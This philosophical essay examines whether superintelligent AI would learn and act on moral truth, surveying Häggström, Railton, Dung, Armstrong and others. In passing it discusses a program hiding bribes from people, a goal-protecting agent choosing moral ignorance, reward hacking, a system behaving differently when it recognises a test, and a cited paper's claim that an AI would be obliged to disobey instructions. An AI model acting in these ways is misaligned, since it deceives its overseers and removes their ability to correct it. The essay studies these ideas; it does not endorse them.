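Reports of people's moral views are often as useful for dealing with people as the moral claims themselves. A Go program that knew people despise bribery would hide its bribes. But Müller and Cannon need the thought that some goals are better than others, or that some things are more important than Go, to make the program reconsider its goal, and a report can't do that. If the program believes only that people think so, it has a reason to expect them to interfere, but no reason to stop playing.

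So the two lists can be separated in a principled way, because a pure predictor would have all the thoughts about bribery and electricity but only reports of the moral thoughts. Müller and Cannon could answer, and it seems right, that this describes an agent without showing that a superintelligence would be like it.

### Considering a goal and keeping it

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström replies that a superintelligence could certainly consider all these thoughts, since humans can. But it might not conclude that they are true, just as a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that wants only to win at Go, Häggström says, "better" means "leads to more wins", so it would deny that keeping a promise is better than breaking it if both lead to the same number of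 wins.

This seems hasty, because an agent that understood people would know that they don't mean "leads to more wins" when they say "better". It could ask whether keeping a promise is better in their sense. A pure predictor would have no answer to that question, which is different from answering no.

Häggström also explains why an agent might keep its goal after thinking about it. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers caring about ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it should nearly always keep its own. An exception would be if a more powerful agent offered to maintain 10^17 paperclips in return for the change, and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found if the maximizer refused.

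The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that if the agent changed its goal for that reason, its goal had never been to maximize paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along. He now admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal of making paperclips. A sufficiently intelligent agent couldn't have such a goal if every agent that intelligent would learn the moral truth and act on it.

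If moral knowledge does motivate, a paperclip maximizer might have a reason to stay ignorant on purpose. Suppose it expects that studying ethics would help it predict people but carry a 30% chance of making it stop producing paperclips. Studying would be worthwhile only if it raised output by at least 43% in the other cases, since 1/0.7 is about 1.43. If the agent can't learn to predict people without acquiring moral knowledge, it has to choose between protecting its goal and improving its forecasts.

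### Do moral and general learning have a common root?

Railton suggests that the choice may be unavoidable. If designers built a general intelligence and then added ethics, someone could presumably remove the ethics without making the system less intelligent. But the ability to respond to evidence and the ability to respond to ethically relevant features may have a common source, in which case removing one could seriously damage the other.

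Most of Railton's evidence comes from child development. Infants depend on the people around them, so they have to learn to predict what those people will do. By nine months, they can tell from someone's behavior what that person is trying to do. A baby may start by assuming that other people's minds are like her own, but her predictions improve when she represents their wants and beliefs separately from hers. Railton compares this to how foraging animals learn where places are relative to each other as well as to themselves.

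Acting ethically requires the same kind of map. To treat people fairly, a child has to know what matters to them and how much, and whether someone who caused harm meant to. Children who are better at understanding other minds also tend to get along better with their peers. Three- and four-year-olds in various cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is unduly harmful or unfair, so they don't just repeat what adults teach them.

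Brain imaging is consistent with this view. Moral judgment relies heavily on a network of brain regions that people also use to remember events, imagine possible futures and work out what others are thinking. The evidence so far suggests that moral judgment uses general-purpose brain systems rather than the specialized moral region researchers once expected to find, though Railton warns that it is too early for a definitive account.

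Railton has also polled his students about runaway trolleys. In one case, you can save five workers only by beckoning to a man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and die. Between 60% and 70% of the students say you should not beckon. In another, you can wave five workers off the track, but a sixth man beside it will see you, step onto it and die. Between 70% and 90% say you should wave. Most students would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving. Railton suspects that their moral intuitions depend partly on what kind of person they imagine would do such a thing. He calls these informal polls only suggestive, but if he is right, people judge acts using some of the same knowledge they use to predict each other.

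All this is good reason to expect that an excellent predictor will represent most of what ethics is about. But agents with very different aims can use the same knowledge. The merchant's agent knows how much the baker will suffer if the merchant breaks his promise, but not whether her suffering makes breaking it wrong. Learning to predict her does not obviously require the agent to find out.

Children may learn both things together because of their other dispositions. Toddlers will try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without being promised a reward. Railton thinks this default cooperativeness is part of how they learn, since a child who trusted nobody until she had proof would never have the experiences that teach her whom to trust. A machine that learned from recordings would not depend on anyone's willingness to play with it. The evidence from psychopathy doesn't settle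 the matter, because poor self-control may explain why psychopaths plan badly.

Whether a good predictor would also acquire moral knowledge depends on how anyone acquires it, and Lu describes several accounts. If moral knowledge requires a special faculty unlike any other, as critics of objective moral facts have said it would, then learning to predict people would not supply that faculty, and Bostrom's missing-faculty reply to the moral objection would be plausible. If ordinary perception and reasoning are enough, a superintelligence would probably have moral knowledge. If our moral intuitions come from evolved feelings, a machine without those feelings might have to rely on people who have them.

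### Knowing what is right and not caring

Dung can accept everything Railton says about learning, because his paperclip-maker is good at moral reasoning and just doesn't care about the results. In a summary of his paper, he says we should expect a smarter person to be better at moral reasoning, other things being equal. He mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists and other intellectuals supported the Nazis. The connection seems loose, though. Armstrong lists brilliant people with every sort of morality, and the worst include two Nazis, the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard.

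Evidence that every very capable agent would acquire moral knowledge would defeat the defense of the orthogonality thesis from moral ignorance, but not Dung's defense, which does not rely on such ignorance.

One objection to Dung is that people often revise their goals. He replies that the human counterparts of a machine's final goal may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Hunger strikers complicate this reply, since they still want food but sometimes put a cause above it.

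Dung's other reply is about how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to collect as much reward as it can under a rule its developers choose, and it can become excellent at this under more or less any rule. Sometimes the rule doesn't match what the developers wanted, and a game-playing program becomes very good at something pointless, such as moving in circles forever to earn points. Dung leaves open whether more capable systems could still be trained under almost any rule. Perhaps only some rules could train a system to handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world, and those rules might limit the goals it ended up with.

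### An Oracle that anyone can consult

Armstrong's argument doesn't depend on whether the superintelligence itself has moral knowledge. It starts with an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone made a given decision. The Oracle is connected to an agent of ordinary human ability, which can have any goal. The agent asks the Oracle what would happen if it took each of several actions, and chooses the one that best serves its goal. Together they make a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence could not have that goal must therefore explain why nobody could build an Oracle.

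If the flour merchant had an Oracle, he could ask it how many customers he would lose by breaking his promise. He could also ask whether breaking it would be wrong, and the Oracle might know. But if he cared only about money, he would have no reason to ask. The merchant and the Oracle together could therefore contain moral knowledge without using it.

Müller and Cannon might object that a real superintelligence would understand the merchant's plan and refuse to help him. Armstrong's argument assumes that someone could build one that simply answers questions. An Oracle that was a pure predictor would at least have no moral objection to helping a swindler. So the case for the Oracle is easier to make if great predictive ability can exist without moral knowledge, or if an agent can have moral knowledge without being motivated by it.

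### Moral ignorance costs more with some goals

The merchant has no reason to ask the Oracle about right and wrong because the answer wouldn't change what he does. Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better an agent can expect to do if it gets the information before it acts. Let U be how well the agent achieves its goal, a an action, and M the moral facts. The value of learning M is

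V = E[maxₐ E(U | a, M)] − maxₐ E(U | a).

The first term is the utility the agent can expect if it learns M before choosing the best action. The second is the utility it can expect if it chooses without M. For a paperclip maximizer, U is the number of paperclips, so V is zero unless M helps it predict how many paperclips its actions will produce. If the agent's goal is to do what is right, U depends directly on M.

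Suppose the guardian of the hill town's orphans has to decide whether to keep them together or send them to live with relatives, and only one of these is right. The townspeople, after much reflection, favor keeping them together. A guardian that wants only to do right scores 1 if it chooses correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so with moral knowledge it would score 1. If it lacks that knowledge but thinks the town's considered opinions are right 70% of the time, it does best to follow them, and its expected score is 0.7, a loss of 0.3. If it has no idea how reliable the town is and treats the two choices as equally likely to be right, its expected score is 0.5, a loss of 0.5.

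A guardian that wanted only to please the town would lose nothing by being morally ignorant. It would keep the orphans together and score 1 by its own standard, even if the children would have been much better off with their relatives.

Ignorance could be an even greater disadvantage for an agent that wanted to choose its own goals well, because the agent might pick a bad goal and then pursue it efficiently for years. Müller and Cannon seem to have this kind of agent in mind when they expect a superintelligence to reflect on what it wants.

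This is why the claim that moral ignorance does not hinder a capable optimizer excludes goals that refer to moral facts. But a well-meaning designer who told an AI to do whatever is right would be giving it such a goal.

### Would superintelligences converge on the moral truth?

*Against Coercion* (2026) expresses the common hope that humans and AI would agree about values if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are. It gives this "a decent chance" but doesn't call it certain, since we don't know what the true values are or how anyone would discover them. An AI that agreed with the moral truth might also disagree with us, and the paper says it would be morally obliged to disobey if it found that our instructions contradicted the true values.

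Häggström mentions a more alarming possibility that Bostrom raised. If the moral truth is that we should maximize pleasure, a superintelligence that acted on it would turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure. Human brains are not very efficient at producing pleasure, so the superintelligence would have a moral reason to replace us.

Convergence is less likely if there is no objective moral truth. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, from the research group Forethought, considers whether future people will come to agree on what is good. It points out that ethics leaves many questions open, so even people who agree that only pleasure matters may disagree about exactly which experience is best. Without a moral truth to guide them, people who reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions, and the same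 seems true of machines.

Armstrong adds that anyone who built a superintelligence for a purpose would try to stop it from converging on some other goal. Designers with immoral aims would do all they could to keep it from becoming moral if they suspected it would. Convergence requires nearly all such efforts to fail. And if designers can't give machines the goals they intend, the machines' goals might just as well diverge.

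A highly capable agent could remain morally ignorant if moral knowledge requires sympathy and sympathy doesn't make an agent more capable. Choosing designs for capability alone would then make neither sympathy nor moral knowledge more common. For example, if developers had 10,000 designs, 100 of them with sympathy, and kept the 500 most capable, about 5 of those 500 would have sympathy, the same 1% as before.

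The result depends on whether sympathy helps at all. If designs with sympathy were twice as likely as the others to be among the most capable, about 10 of the 500 would have it. That is only 2%, but if developers repeatedly made new designs from the ones they kept and selected again, the odds of a design having sympathy would double each round. After seven rounds, more than half the designs would have it. If sympathetic designs did worse, perhaps because they refused some profitable tasks, they would become rarer each round.

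### How sympathy or moral knowledge might arise anyway

Developers don't choose AI systems for capability alone, and they train many of these systems on text written by people who feel sympathy. Language models may acquire some second-hand moral knowledge from this text. Railton points out that language programs can learn grammar without being taught it, just by learning to predict sentences. He thinks machines might similarly learn to recognize what is ethically important by watching people interact. A machine that learns this way could also write as a sympathetic person would while feeling nothing.

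Sympathy might also develop as a by-product of working with others. Railton imagines machines that keep an elderly person company or merge into heavy traffic, and must work out what others need and when to give way. They might come to give weight to other people's interests because doing so makes joint work go better. But a machine that cooperated only because cooperation served its goals might stop when it no longer did. Even a machine that reliably cared about its partners might not care about people who had nothing to offer, such as the orphans.

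The third possibility is that developers will deliberately train machines to be moral. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI could have a sense of justice without being sentient. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act from them.

Understanding and applying the principles is easier than acting from them. Rawls expected ordinary citizens to learn the principles at school and to be able to tell, for example, whether a policy would take away some group's basic liberties. Acting from the principles takes more than obedience, because someone who obeys only while it suits him will stop when the balance of power shifts in his favor. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think Rawls wanted citizens whose commitment would survive such a shift, and that it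 doesn't matter what the commitment feels like. In a machine, it might come from training, a written statement of principles, or software that blocks unjust actions. Researchers could test it by simulating votes in which the machine was sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, though Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that a sophisticated system might recognize the test and behave differently.

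If they are right, a machine doesn't need sympathy to have a sense of justice. But they don't think current AI systems have one, and they don't expect it to emerge on its own in future systems. Developers would most likely have to design and train for it. This fits the argument about choosing designs for capability, although their reasons don't assume that a sense of justice requires sympathy.

This kind of sense of justice differs from moral knowledge. Rawls wanted people with very different religions and philosophies to be able to accept his principles, so he did not base them on any disputed view about what makes moral claims true. A machine could reliably follow such principles because they were the agreed terms, without knowing whether they were correct. It would be the reverse of Dung's paperclip-maker, which has the right moral answers and ignores them. A baker could safely sign a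 contract with this machine, but if the agreed terms unjustly left out the foreign herders, the machine would leave them out too.
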